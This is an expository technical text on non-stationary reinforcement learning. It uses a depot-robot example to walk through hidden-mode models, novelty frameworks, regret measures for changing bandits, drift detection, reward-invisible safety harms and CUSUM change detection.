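The robot applied the same two formulas at every reading, and neither has a step for declaring that the rules have changed. An observer would still say that the robot detected a change at about the fourth reading. If the first low reading had come from a bump and the next had been an ordinary one, which is 9 times more likely under A, the odds would have dropped back to about 0.001.

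The robot stays responsive because it allows for switching. A robot that believed the yard had one permanent but unknown condition would need 100 low readings to cancel 100 ordinary ones. With the switch probability included, $\bar b$ never falls below 0.001, so four low readings are enough however long the dry spell has lasted.

The robot doesn't need an alarm to act on its belief either. Suppose driving gently on a dry floor loses 1 unit of reward because it takes longer, and driving briskly on ice loses 50 units on average. Gentle driving is then better for the next step once the odds of ice exceed 1 to 50, which happens at the second reading. If brisk driving on ice lost only 2 units, the robot would wait for the third. Two robots with the same beliefs but different losses would therefore appear to notice the ice at different times.

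Drift can also be described by a fixed rule. In a monograph, Kumar and other colleagues work through an example in which an agent uses noisy readings to track a hidden value that changes a little at each step. The value at each step is $\eta$ times the previous one plus a fresh random disturbance, so an $\eta$ near 1 means slow change. The agent keeps a running estimate and moves it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new reading. At the noise level in the example, the best $\alpha$ is about 0.59 when $\eta$ is 0.9 and 0.25 when $\eta$ is 0.99. The estimate never settles, although the environment's rule and the agent's rule both stay fixed. With unlimited memory and the best $\alpha$, the agent's method is a Kalman filter, the standard engineering method for tracking a moving quantity through noise.

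Each environment therefore has two descriptions, one with changing rules and one with a changing hidden state. They assign the same probability to every possible stream of readings, so no data could show that one is right and the other wrong. Researchers choose between them on practical grounds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (2020) notes that an agent that knew the hidden task parameters would face a fully observable MDP, and its method estimates those parameters and passes the estimate to a standard algorithm. *Adaptive World Models* (2024) notes that a POMDP could in theory include slowly changing tasks in its hidden state, but represents the task with a separate variable.

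Representing the task as a separate variable can make a model much easier to learn. Choi and colleagues tested this on a traffic-light problem with 8 visible states, 3 traffic modes and 2 actions. By their formulas, the model with separate modes has 393 parameters, while the equivalent POMDP has 1,152. Their learning algorithm for the smaller model improved substantially faster with added data than the general POMDP algorithm. It also worked on problems with several hundred states and a few modes, where the POMDP algorithm did not finish in a reasonable time.

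### When the agent cannot list every task

The robot could do the calculation because someone had given it a complete list of tasks, the probability of a switch and the likelihood of each reading. Choi and colleagues also assume that the number of modes is known, and they say that learning is impossible if the environment changes with no regularity.

An incomplete list of values for the hidden variable can lead a robot that reasons perfectly to a false conclusion. Suppose the yard is dry and the low readings come from a failing speed sensor, but the robot's hidden variable can only be "dry" or "icy". After a fifth low reading, the odds for ice reach about 66 to 1, a probability of over 98 percent. Adding "failing sensor" to the list is necessary but not sufficient. If ice and a failing sensor make a low reading equally likely, the readings don't change the odds between them, which still depend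 on the designer's assumptions.

Longer lists of conditions soon become unmanageable. Twenty conditions that may or may not hold, such as ice, a heavy load or a worn motor on one wheel, give 1,048,576 combinations, and a table of every possible switch between combinations would need about a trillion entries. So a real agent has to compress its history into something much smaller.

Khurram Javed, then a doctoral student at the University of Alberta, generalised this as the big world hypothesis. According to a summary of his talk by Amii (2023), an Alberta research institute, the world in many problems is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which could not represent the best policy even with infinite data. Javed concluded that algorithms that need little computation and keep learning are promising in such worlds. An agent that cannot store a good policy for the whole yard can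 still store one for the part it is in and replace it when it moves on. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (2025) studies agents that can retain only limited information, and describes the Kalman filter as the special case in which the agent's capacity is infinite.

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, build the agent's limits into the meaning of non-stationarity. They write $X_{t+1}$ for the next observation and $U_t$ for everything the agent has retained by time $t$. An environment is non-stationary with respect to an agent if

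$$\limsup_{t \to \infty}\; I(X_{t+1};\, X_{t+2:\infty} \mid U_t) > 0$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much the next observation would improve predictions of all later ones for someone who already has $U_t$. The condition holds if this amount does not shrink to zero. The same environment can then be stationary for an agent with unlimited memory and non-stationary for one that forgets. Kumar and colleagues point out that their definition is relative to a particular agent, much as Abel and colleagues' definition is relative to a basis.

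Their example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and its two neighbours'. The rule fits in an eight-line table and never changes, yet it can carry out any computation, given a long enough row. The agent sees only some of the cells and has to predict what they will do next. In a small experiment, deeper neural networks made fewer errors, and the decline roughly followed the curve that Kumar and colleagues want from a big world. In the simplest version of that curve, cutting the error to a tenth always takes ten times the capacity, so no network of practical size is ever big enough.

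But the definition is broader than the ordinary meaning of change. Suppose the depot's gate opens and closes at random and usually stays as it is for a few minutes. Seeing the gate open now improves the forecast for the next minute, so the yard is non-stationary even for a robot that remembers everything and knows the gate's exact probabilities. By the same reasoning, the switching yard, whose rules are fixed, is non-stationary for the robot that tracks its belief perfectly. The formula detects whether new information keeps arriving, not whether the rules have changed. Even a constant supply of new information does not always make learning worthwhile. Kumar and colleagues mention worlds in which every part of the past is equally informative, so an agent whose memory is full gains nothing by replacing old information with new.

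### An agent made of the same stuff as its world

Lewandowski and colleagues derive the limits on an agent's memory from its place inside its environment, rather than from hardware that a bigger computer could replace. They start from worlds that can run any computation and in which every location follows the same local rule, such as Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of cells that turn black or white according to their eight neighbours. An agent is a finite patch of the grid. The cells around the patch supply its observations, the colours inside it are its memory, and the world's rule carries out its computation.

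Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many hidden states. The problem can therefore still be rewritten with fixed rules, but no agent could store the list of states this requires. They also prove that the size of the patch limits the agent's capacity, so there are always patterns of behaviour it cannot produce. Enlarging the patch raises this limit but does not remove it, because the grid is always larger.

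Lewandowski and colleagues also show that an agent does worse if it stops learning, but this result applies to agents whose goal is to maximise interactivity. They define interactivity as the complexity of the agent's future behaviour minus the complexity that remains once its past is known, where complexity is the length of the shortest program that would reproduce the behaviour. Nobody can compute that length in general, so in practice they compare two predictors of the agent's own experience, one frozen and one still learning, and reward the agent for the difference in their errors. If the learning predictor stops too, the difference is zero, so an agent with this goal must keep learning almost by construction. The theorem doesn't establish whether a robot rewarded for delivering parcels would do worse if it stopped learning.

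In the accompanying experiment, the agent observed only its own actions, so all the non-stationarity came from its own learning. Agents whose policies were deep linear networks sustained a shifting, wave-like pattern of actions that the learning predictor could follow but the frozen one could not. Deep networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity did not sustain it.

### One set of dynamics or many

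Designers can also do without tasks by enlarging the visible state. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, use the example of pushing boxes. If the state records only how far along a line a box is, the same push from the same position can have different results in different tasks. No single model can then be right for all of them unless someone tells the agent which task it is in. If the state covers the whole scene, one model can represent the physics of every task.

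Liu and colleagues therefore assume one set of dynamics for all tasks and let only the reward and the starting conditions differ. Their agent learns a single world model and uses it to plan for whatever reward function it receives. The model is a wide, shallow network with one adjustable layer, which the agent keeps close to the least-squares fit to all its experience. Old data stay in the fit, so the model does not forget when the task changes. On a benchmark they designed with a consistent state, their agent outperformed agents that used deep world models with several standard methods for reducing forgetting.

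This approach needs a state that includes whatever distinguishes one task from another. Suppose the depot robot's state leaves out the floor's grip, and the same command has produced 900 readings of 1.0 on dry ground and 100 of 0.7 on ice. The least-squares prediction is 0.97, which is wrong on both surfaces. With a grip sensor, the same model could predict 1.0 and 0.7 correctly, and the frost would be an ordinary change of state. Liu and colleagues accept that without either a task label or a unified state, the problem becomes a POMDP, in which the agent must infer the task.

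### New to the world, to the sensors or to the agent

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, keep the world and the agent's view of it apart by defining novelty separately for each. They write $E_t$ for the record of every world state the agent has been through, which is a full history and not the agent's memory. A new world state $\check w$ is a world novelty if

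$$\min_{w \in E_t} D_w(w, \check w) > \delta_w$$

$D_w$ measures how different two world states are for the purposes of the task. The new state counts as novel if it differs from every past state by more than the threshold $\delta_w$. Observation novelty has the same form, with its own measure $D_o$ and threshold $\delta_o$, but compares the states as the sensors record them. Agent novelty uses no distance or threshold. It occurs when the agent's own recognition function matches the input to none of its known states or labels it as novel.

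These can come apart in several ways, each with a name. For the depot robot, assuming that a gap of 0.3 metres per second exceeds the threshold for observations, they include the following:

| Case | World novelty | Observation novelty | Agent novelty | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ice, which the robot flags | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous |
| First ice, which the robot files as a bump | Yes | Yes | No | Ignored |
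| Crack in an axle, with no effect on readings yet | Yes | No | No | Imperceptible and ignored |
| Speed sensor starts to fail on dry ground, and the robot flags it | No | Yes | Yes | Faux |
| Second winter's ice, flagged because the robot has forgotten the first | No | No | Yes | Faux |

The last row shows that a novelty is not the same as a task change, because when the ice returns, the task changes but nothing in the world is new. The failing sensor and the forgotten ice also have the same name, although they require opposite responses.

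Boult and colleagues separate harmful from harmless novelties by the regret they cause, which is the extra loss compared with the best action. They tested agents that assumed the wrong physics and could not adapt in CartPole, a simulated game in which a cart must keep a pole upright. Reasonable changes to gravity or to the strength of each push did not affect the score, but a steady sideways force lowered it. They calculate regret once from the true state of the world and once from the sensor readings, and they call a novelty a "nuisance" if the two results differ greatly. The robot that speeds up to correct a low reading from its failing sensor is an example, because its speed seems right from the readings but is actually too high.

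A later paper, *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022), applies the framework to software that identifies what people are doing in videos, but it uses "nuisance" differently. There the word mainly means a novelty that is irrelevant to the task, such as a dancer in a shirt of a new colour, which the software should tolerate. The difference matters for safety because an engineer who applied that advice to a nuisance in Boult and colleagues' sense could end up tolerating the broken speed sensor.

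The framework also lets the designer decide what counts as part of the world. Boult and colleagues treat sensing as a separate step between the world and the agent, and give a transmission glitch as an example of a new observation of a scene that is not new. Prijatelj and colleagues, however, describe a knocked-over camera as a novelty in the world. If the designer counts the depot robot's speed sensor as part of the world, its failure becomes a real novelty instead of a faux one, even though the sensor and its readings are the same. Boult and colleagues acknowledge this freedom, noting that each choice of spaces, distances and thresholds gives a different theory of novelty, and that there are infinitely many such theories for any task.

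### Sudden and impossible to anticipate

Balloch's dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024), narrows the problem to make experiments manageable. It defines a novelty as "a sudden, unanticipatable, previously unseen change in an interactive environment" that turns a source task or environment into a target one. The problem then involves only two MDPs, one before the change and one after. Like Sutton and Barto, Balloch counts the agent's body and sensors as part of the environment.

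Balloch's test worlds are small grids whose rules change. In one, a door that used to open with a yellow key now needs a blue one. In another, lava that used to end the episode becomes safe and opens a shortcut to the goal, but the agent can only discover this by stepping on it. DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model and trains inside it, never found the shortcut, so nothing in its experience changed even though the world had.

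The definition fits the first night a yard freezes. It leaves out tyres that wear down gradually, and it leaves out the second winter, because the robot has already seen ice. Balloch lists gradual change as a gap, along with the changing behaviour of other agents and the lack of any measure of how large a change is. The word "unanticipatable" is also a problem because it depends on the agent. The robot that gave ice a probability of 0.001 per step had anticipated it, so even the first frost would not be a novelty for that robot.

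### Real modes or a designer's labels

The case for treating tasks as real is that some changes fall into distinct kinds. Water freezes at a definite temperature, and every wheeled robot in the yard then slips, whatever tasks its designer has defined. Choi and colleagues expect many environments to have a few modes that each last for some time. In such environments, a model with modes needs less data to learn. A designer also cannot make two tasks distinguishable just by naming them. If a robot's list split the dry yard into "Monday" and "Tuesday" tasks that gave every reading the same likelihood, no reading would favour one over the other.

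The case for treating tasks as labels starts with how researchers create them. Kumar and colleagues criticise benchmarks such as Permuted MNIST, in which the experimenter scrambles the pixels of handwritten digit images in a new way for each task. The boundaries between these tasks are sharp because the experimenter created them. The lift system's three modes are also an approximation. Choi and colleagues say that a few modes are enough in practice and that more may help little, but this doesn't show that the building itself has a definite number of modes. The same frost can be a change of task for a robot with only a speed sensor and a change of state for a robot whose camera shows the ice.

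The claim about labels holds for the number of tasks and for the line between a task and a state, but not for the underlying physical differences, since both robots will slide into the wall if they brake at the usual place. Ice, a worn motor and a failing sensor are different conditions whatever anyone calls them, but a robot can respond differently to each only if its model can represent each one separately and its sensor readings differ between them.

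## Which changes are large enough to matter?

The depot robot could in principle represent every yard condition separately, but many differences between conditions do not affect what it should do. Learning theorists usually judge whether a change matters by how much reward an agent loses if it carries on as before. They have developed this approach most fully for the multi-armed bandit, a reinforcement learning problem with only one state. Each of $K$ options has its own average reward. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent picks one option and receives a reward between 0 and 1, but does not find out what the other options would have given in that round.

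The standard measure of loss is dynamic regret:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \max_{a} \mu_t(a) - \mu_t(a_t) \Big)$$

Here $\mu_t(a)$ is the average reward of option $a$ in round $t$, and $a_t$ is the option the agent picked. An agent that falls 0.1 short of the best option in each of 200 rounds has a dynamic regret of 20. Static regret instead compares the agent with a single fixed choice. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) calls this comparison inappropriate when the best policy may change.

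A useful guarantee ensures that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. No such guarantee is possible if the environment can change arbitrarily, so each one depends on a measure of how much the environment changes.

### Counting changes and adding up their sizes

The simplest measure is the number of changes $L$, meaning the number of rounds in which the average reward of at least one option differs from the round before. Levy, Touitou and Rosenberg (2026), in *Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes*, give the best achievable dynamic regret in the worst case as about

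$$\sqrt{(L+1)KT}$$

The formula follows from the reward lost to learning when nothing changes. To tell apart two options whose averages differ by $\delta$, an agent needs on the order of $1/\delta^2$ tries. Over $n$ rounds, it may therefore miss differences of about $\sqrt{K/n}$, and losing that much in every round adds up to $\sqrt{Kn}$. An agent that starts afresh after each of $L$ evenly spaced changes has this loss $L+1$ times, on stretches of $T/(L+1)$ rounds, which gives the formula.

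A count treats a tiny change like a huge one. The total variation $V$ adds up sizes instead:

$$V = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_{a} |\mu_t(a) - \mu_{t-1}(a)|$$

The matching guarantee is about $\sqrt{KT} + (KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The second term comes from a trade-off over how much history to keep. If the agent uses only the last $w$ rounds, noise adds about $T\sqrt{K/w}$ to its total regret and out-of-date readings add about $wV$. The best choice of $w$ makes the two roughly equal, at $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

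Suppose the reward from one of two options rises by a billionth every round for a million rounds. Then $L$ is 999,999 and the first formula gives a regret of about 1.4 million, which is useless because an agent can lose at most 1 per round, or one million in total. But $V$ is 0.001, so the second formula gives about 2,700.

Theorists call an upper limit on $V$ a variation budget. An agent that knows the budget can use it to rule out options. For rewards without noise, Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, tries each option once and discards any that trails the best by more than twice the budget. If the budget is 0.1, an option at 0.5 can never overtake one at 0.8, because the first can rise to at most 0.6 and the second can fall to at most 0.7. This reasoning assumes the limit will hold in the future, and Zhang warns against using the filter without a valid limit.

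In a full MDP, rewards and transition probabilities can change separately, and *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each its own budget. Frost in the depot yard, for example, may count only towards the transition budget.

Counting all changes together can also exaggerate the difficulty when only a few options are volatile. Levy and colleagues consider options that fall into $M$ known classes, where class $m$ has $K_m$ options and at most $L_m$ changes. Their guarantee replaces $(L+1)K$ with $M\sum_m (L_m+1)K_m$. Suppose an online shop has 990 steady items and 10 fashionable ones whose appeal changes 99 times. The first expression gives 100 × 1,000, or 100,000, and the second gives 2 × (990 + 1,000), or 3,980. Guaranteed regret grows with the square root of these values, so it falls to about a fifth. The algorithm gets this improvement by resetting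 only the class in which it detects a change.

### A change that does not alter the best choice

Suppose the depot robot has two routes across the yard and gets a reward for each delivery. The average reward is 0.8 on route A and 0.5 on route B. After some weeks the depot repairs part of route B, and its average rises to 0.7. The rewards have changed, but the robot should still take A. Later, route A becomes congested and its average falls to 0.6, so B is better by 0.1.

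Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, argue that a change like the repair should not affect a good learner, and count only the number of times $S$ that the best option changes. Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, go further, because even a change of best option can be too small or too brief to matter. They say that option $a$ incurs significant regret between rounds $s_1$ and $s_2$ if

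$$\sum_{t=s_1}^{s_2} \Big( \max_{a'} \mu_t(a') - \mu_t(a) \Big) \ge \sqrt{K(s_2 - s_1)}$$

The right-hand side is roughly the unavoidable regret from learning over that many rounds. A significant shift occurs as soon as every option has incurred significant regret at some time since the last such shift. Until then, at least one option has incurred no more regret than learning from scratch would have.

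After the congestion starts, a robot that stays with A loses 0.1 per delivery, or $0.1n$ over $n$ deliveries, while the regret from learning is about $\sqrt{2n}$. Both equal 20 at 200 deliveries, so A incurs significant regret after about 200 deliveries (leaving out constants). A significant shift requires that B has incurred significant regret too, but that happened long ago, because a loss of 0.3 per delivery adds up to more than the regret from learning after about 22 deliveries. The significant shift therefore occurs about 200 deliveries after the congestion starts.

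If the congestion clears after 100 deliveries, the robot that stayed with route A has lost 10, which is less than the roughly 14 it would have lost while learning a new route. No significant shift occurs, even though the best route has changed twice.

The table applies the four measures to the original story, with lasting congestion, over a million deliveries. The last column gives the order of the worst-case regret, without constants or logarithms, and is not a forecast.

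| Measure | Value | Form of guarantee | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes, $L$ | 2 | $\sqrt{(L+1)KT}$ | 2,400 |
| Total variation, $V$ | 0.4 | $\sqrt{KT} + (KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 10,700 |
| Changes of best option, $S$ | 1 | $\sqrt{(S+1)KT}$ | 2,000 |
| Significant shifts, $\tilde L$ | 1 | $\sqrt{(\tilde L+1)KT}$ | 2,000 |

The differences are small here because little happens, but they can be very large. Nguyen, Gaucher and Vernade (2025), in *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits*, note that if all options rise and fall together, $L$ and $V$ can grow in proportion to $T$ without any significant shift. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024) illustrates a case in which an option is never the best but always good enough. Suppose two routes swap averages of 0.8 and 0.5 after every delivery, while a third stays at 0.79. The best route changes every time, but a robot that keeps to the third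 loses only 0.01 per delivery and would take about 30,000 deliveries to incur significant regret.

The robot has no access to the true averages, so it cannot apply the definition directly. Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm, META, picks at random from a set of candidate routes and drops a route once another has clearly produced higher rewards over some period. At random times it tries dropped routes again, in case one has improved. When no candidates are left, it starts again with all of them. META works without being given the number of shifts in advance.

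The situations a change affects can matter as well as its size. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2023) studies agents that see some information about the current situation before they choose. It counts only the shifts that the agent encounters. If route B floods only at night and the robot gets no night deliveries, the flooding doesn't count.

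### What the guarantees leave out

The guarantees describe how regret grows, but their constants and logarithms can be so large that a guarantee has no practical use. META's formal guarantee multiplies the regret term by the cube of $\log T$, which is about 2,600 for a million rounds. Even with no shifts and a leading constant of 1, the bound for two options is about 3.7 million, more than any agent could lose in a million rounds. Suk and Kpotufe note that a modified threshold would reduce the logarithmic factor.

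*Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) examines MASTER, a well-known algorithm that runs copies of an ordinary learner over different lengths of time and restarts them when either of two tests indicates a change. The paper proves that neither test can raise an alarm unless the planned run has at least 1.24 billion steps. For the simplest two-option bandit, with the settings originally proposed for MASTER, the minimum is 143 billion. The regret guarantee is larger than the number of steps for runs of up to about 400 trillion steps.

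At sixty decisions a second, those three figures come to about eight months, 75 years and more than 200,000 years. In simulations of bandits with sudden changes, MASTER consistently did worse than methods that restarted when a standard change detector raised an alarm. The measures may still correctly describe which changes matter, but an algorithm with the best possible growth rate can be a poor choice for a robot that has to detect ice within a single winter.

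### A significant shift in a world that never changes

In Suk and Kpotufe's original definition, significant shifts depend only on the true average rewards, not on the agent's choices. When there are infinitely many options, the agent cannot try them all, and there may always be a good one it hasn't tried, so the condition that every option has failed would never be met. Suk and Kim (2025), in *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits*, therefore count only the options the agent has tried, which makes significant shifts depend on its choices.

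As a result, Suk and Kim point out, an agent that tries one option and commits to it can trigger a significant shift even if the environment never changes. Suppose that average rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the agent's only option always has an average reward of 0.6. The agent falls 0.4 short of the maximum in each round, and under their definition (with its constant set to 1) this poor search causes a significant shift at the seventh round.

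Suk and Kim defend the measure by arguing that no good algorithm searches so little. With rewards spread evenly, any algorithm with the best achievable regret has to try on the order of 1,000 options in a million rounds. Those options will very probably include one good enough to prevent a significant shift until its reward drops. This defence is reasonable for comparing good algorithms, but an engineer who doesn't yet know whether an agent is good can't treat a significant shift under this definition as proof that the world has changed.

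### Real and virtual drift

Researchers who study data streams draw a related distinction between real and virtual drift. They write $X$ for a model's inputs and $Y$ for the outcome it predicts. In real drift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, so the same inputs lead to different outcomes. In virtual drift, only $P(X)$ changes, so the model receives a different mix of inputs but the link between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

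For the depot robot, $X$ might be a camera image and a motor command, and $Y$ the resulting speed. If the camera cannot show ice, frost causes real drift, because the same image and command are now followed by a lower speed. If the robot starts working more after dark, it sees more dark images, but each command has the same effect as before. This is virtual drift, and a model that already predicts well in the dark does not need to be updated.

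*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) shows that the two main families of detectors cannot tell real drift from virtual drift. Error-based detectors raise an alarm when a model makes more mistakes, which happens after real drift but also when virtual drift brings more inputs on which the model was always weak. Engineers who retrain after every such alarm treat all drift as real. Input-based detectors compare old and new inputs without looking at outcomes, so they can report only virtual drift and miss a pure change in $P(Y \mid X)$.

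Oda's method compares a window of older data with a window of recent data. If $Z$ is the window that an example came from, the information that the data carry about $Z$ splits into two parts:

$$I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y \mid X)$$

The first part measures how well the inputs alone identify which window an example came from. The second measures how much the outcome helps identify the window once the inputs are known, and it is zero if $P(Y \mid X)$ has not changed. Oda estimates both parts by training two classifiers to guess the window, one from inputs alone and one from inputs and outcomes, and comparing their errors.

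The method also has a third verdict, "incomparable", for cases where the inputs alone identify the window almost perfectly. For two windows of equal size, the two parts together cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so in these cases the second part is close to zero whether or not the old relationship still holds. For example, a robot moved from the yard to a beach has no comparable old data. Oda recommends collecting new data in such cases.

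The main tests used artificial streams of 20,000 examples, with either one change halfway through or none. In 40 runs, Oda's method gave no false alarms, detected all 30 changes and identified the type correctly each time. With so few runs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 9 percent. At its default settings, DDM, a popular error-based detector, gave alarms in 80 percent of the runs without a change. D3, an input-based detector, missed every real drift.

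Oda's method took 500 to 1,650 examples to detect a change, which was slower than some of its rivals. WATCH, an earlier monitor that also distinguishes types of change, needed 34 to 51 examples on one kind of sharp change. But it missed three of five subtler changes when Oda tuned it to avoid false alarms.

Oda also tested whether the diagnosis was useful. On one stream with real drift, retraining after alarms raised average accuracy from 60.4 to 86.2 percent. On the stream with virtual drift, retraining used 2,000 labelled examples and raised accuracy from 89.4 to 89.6 percent. Retraining only when the diagnosis was real drift kept the full gain on the first stream and avoided using those labels on the second.

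But a failing speed sensor also changes $P(Y \mid X)$, so following the method would mean retraining on the sensor's false readings. Oda's tests had no such faults, and their outcomes were always correct.

An agent's actions affect the data it receives. If the robot learns to prefer route B, it sees more of route B. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates the source of a shift from its effects on the data, and does not count a mismatch caused by ordinary policy updates as a change in the environment. It leaves open how to identify an unknown source from the data alone.

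### When old knowledge should be enough

An agent may not need a new learning phase if the rules its model has learned still hold. Mesbah and Wu (2026) argue this for world models in *Before We Adapt*. They divide an agent's context into behavioural rules, such as how actions move the agent, and physical circumstances, such as the layout of a building. The agent should reuse what it knows if the relevant rules stay the same and adapt if only some of them still apply, but it must acquire new knowledge if the rules are new.

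Mesbah and Wu tested the easiest case, reuse, in a simulated building with four rooms. They trained two kinds of world model in one room and measured their predictions in the other three without further training. When the models received the agent's position on a map, errors grew in the new rooms, especially far from the positions seen in training. Predictions were much more stable when the models received distances to nearby obstacles instead, and fell in between when they received both.

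Part of the error arises because a model whose only input is its map position has no information about where the walls of a new room are. Separate tests therefore changed the location and the layout one at a time. Mesbah and Wu also regard the distance inputs as an optimistic case, because those inputs suit this kind of move unusually well.

Even so, the experiment shows a problem with any test that uses prediction errors to judge how important a change is. If the depot's owner moves the robot to an identical yard across the road, a model that relies on map coordinates may predict badly, although the floor, motors and sensors behave as before. The prediction errors would be large, but the remedy might be to choose better inputs rather than to relearn how the robot moves.

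### Harm that the reward does not show

Suppose the town opens a footpath across route A, and each delivery on A now has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. The robot's reward depends only on parcels, and A's average reward is still 0.8. No average reward has changed, so $L$, $V$, $S$ and the number of significant shifts, all computed from the rewards, are zero. Suk and Kpotufe would call route A "safe", but they use the word to mean only that an option has low regret. Regret-based tests of whether a novelty is harmful or merely a nuisance also miss any harm that the reward omits.

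Adding the harm to the reward only partly solves the problem. Suppose that a collision scores 0 and every other delivery, by either route, scores 1. Route A then loses 0.0001 per delivery on average. By Suk and Kpotufe's threshold for two options, that loss becomes significant only after 200 million deliveries, when the robot would have hit about 20,000 people. The threshold is so high because it allows for very noisy rewards, whereas these rewards hardly vary. With a threshold that took the low variance into account, as Zhang's formulas do, the loss would become significant after about five collisions. That is far better, but it is still poor for a safety test because several accidents have to happen first.

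Experiments also show that an agent can earn a high reward while behaving unsafely. In simulations for *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), an agent without safety constraints kept a high reward under the strongest changes but committed substantially more safety violations than constrained agents. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight safety-constrained algorithms on simulated diabetes patients. Policies that respected the safety limits on the training patients often broke them on new patients. A reward-based test might have caught some of these failures, because the simulator's reward tracks clinical measures of blood sugar. However, Kwon and colleagues note that most studies of how agents cope with changed conditions measure mainly reward.

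The alternative is to measure harm separately. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a set of unsafe states $\mathcal{U}$ and records a violation whenever the agent is in one, whatever the reward:

$$v_t = \mathbf{1}\{s_t \in \mathcal{U}\}$$

Theorists can then give safety its own variation budget. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) does this for MDPs with an added safety requirement, using one budget for changes in the function that defines the requirement and another for changes in the transition probabilities. In one of its two settings, the agent must know in advance how much each can vary within each stretch of learning. Under such a scheme, the opening of the footpath would count as a change only if the designer had thought to include pedestrians.

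Guarantees about violations also often concern averages. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) requires both regret and total violation to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$. A total violation that grows like the square root of $T$ meets that condition. If each collision counted as one unit of violation, this growth would allow about 1,000 collisions in a million deliveries.

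## Why is an outlier hard to tell from the start of a lasting change?

The depot robot has to work out whether something has changed before it can judge whether the change matters. It cannot tell from a single low speed reading because, as Chen and Liu showed, a one-off disturbance and a lasting step look the same when they fall on the newest observation. Further readings help, and a small calculation shows how much.

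Suppose that at each step a lasting change begins with probability 0.001, and an outlier occurs with probability 0.01, independently of any other outlier. Suppose also that either would explain a surprising reading equally well. After one surprising reading, the odds of a change against an outlier are 0.001 to 0.01, or 0.1. If the next reading is just as surprising, the outlier explanation needs a second independent outlier, so its probability drops to 0.0001. The change explanation needs nothing further, because a change that has begun carries on. The odds are now 10, and a third such reading raises them to 1,000. (Mixed explanations, such as an outlier followed by a change, barely affect these figures.)

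Instead of outliers, the surprising readings could come from a speed sensor that sticks at a low value. This fault starts with probability 0.001 per step, the same as a change, and persists at each step with probability 0.99. After one surprising reading, a change and a stuck sensor are equally likely. Each further reading multiplies the probability of the fault explanation by 0.99, which hardly reduces it.

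| Surprising readings in a row | Odds of a change against outliers | Odds of a change against a stuck sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.02 |
| 100 | $10^{197}$ | 2.7 |

It would take about 460 readings to reach odds of 100 to 1 against the sensor being stuck. If the sensor stays stuck until somebody repairs it, the fault persists with probability 1 and more readings don't change the odds. Persistence therefore distinguishes a lasting change from an outlier, but not from a lasting fault.

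Many harmless disturbances also last more than one reading. A sensor that reports sixty times a second may give several low readings while a wheel crosses one bump. If each outlier is followed by another with probability 0.8, the odds of a change start at 0.1 as before but take 22 readings instead of two to reach 10. The right wait therefore depends on how long passing disturbances usually last, which the readings since the surprise cannot show.

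### Adding up the evidence

Statisticians call the general problem sequential change detection. Readings arrive one at a time, and after each one the detector must either raise an alarm or wait. The classic method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page published in 1954. It needs two probability distributions for a reading, $f_0$ for before the change and $f_1$ for after it, and it keeps a running score:

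$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log \frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right)$$

The logarithm is positive when the reading $x_t$ is more likely after a change than before it, and negative when the reverse is true. The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $h$. The score cannot fall below zero, so the first icy readings after a long dry autumn do not have to offset a large negative score.

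Suppose the robot's speed readings average 1.0 metre per second on dry ground and 0.7 on ice, with bell-shaped noise that has a standard deviation of 0.15. Then the logarithm works out as $13.3 \times (0.85 - x_t)$. A reading of 0.7 adds 2 to the score and a reading of 1.0 subtracts 2. On ice, the score climbs by about 2 per reading, so the typical delay is about $h/2$ readings. A standard result guarantees that the average time between false alarms is at least $e^h$ readings. At sixty readings a second, this gives the following trade-off:

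| Threshold $h$ | Typical delay | Guaranteed average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 readings | 2.5 seconds |
| 10 | 5 readings | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 8 readings | 15 hours |
| 20 | 10 readings | 3 months |

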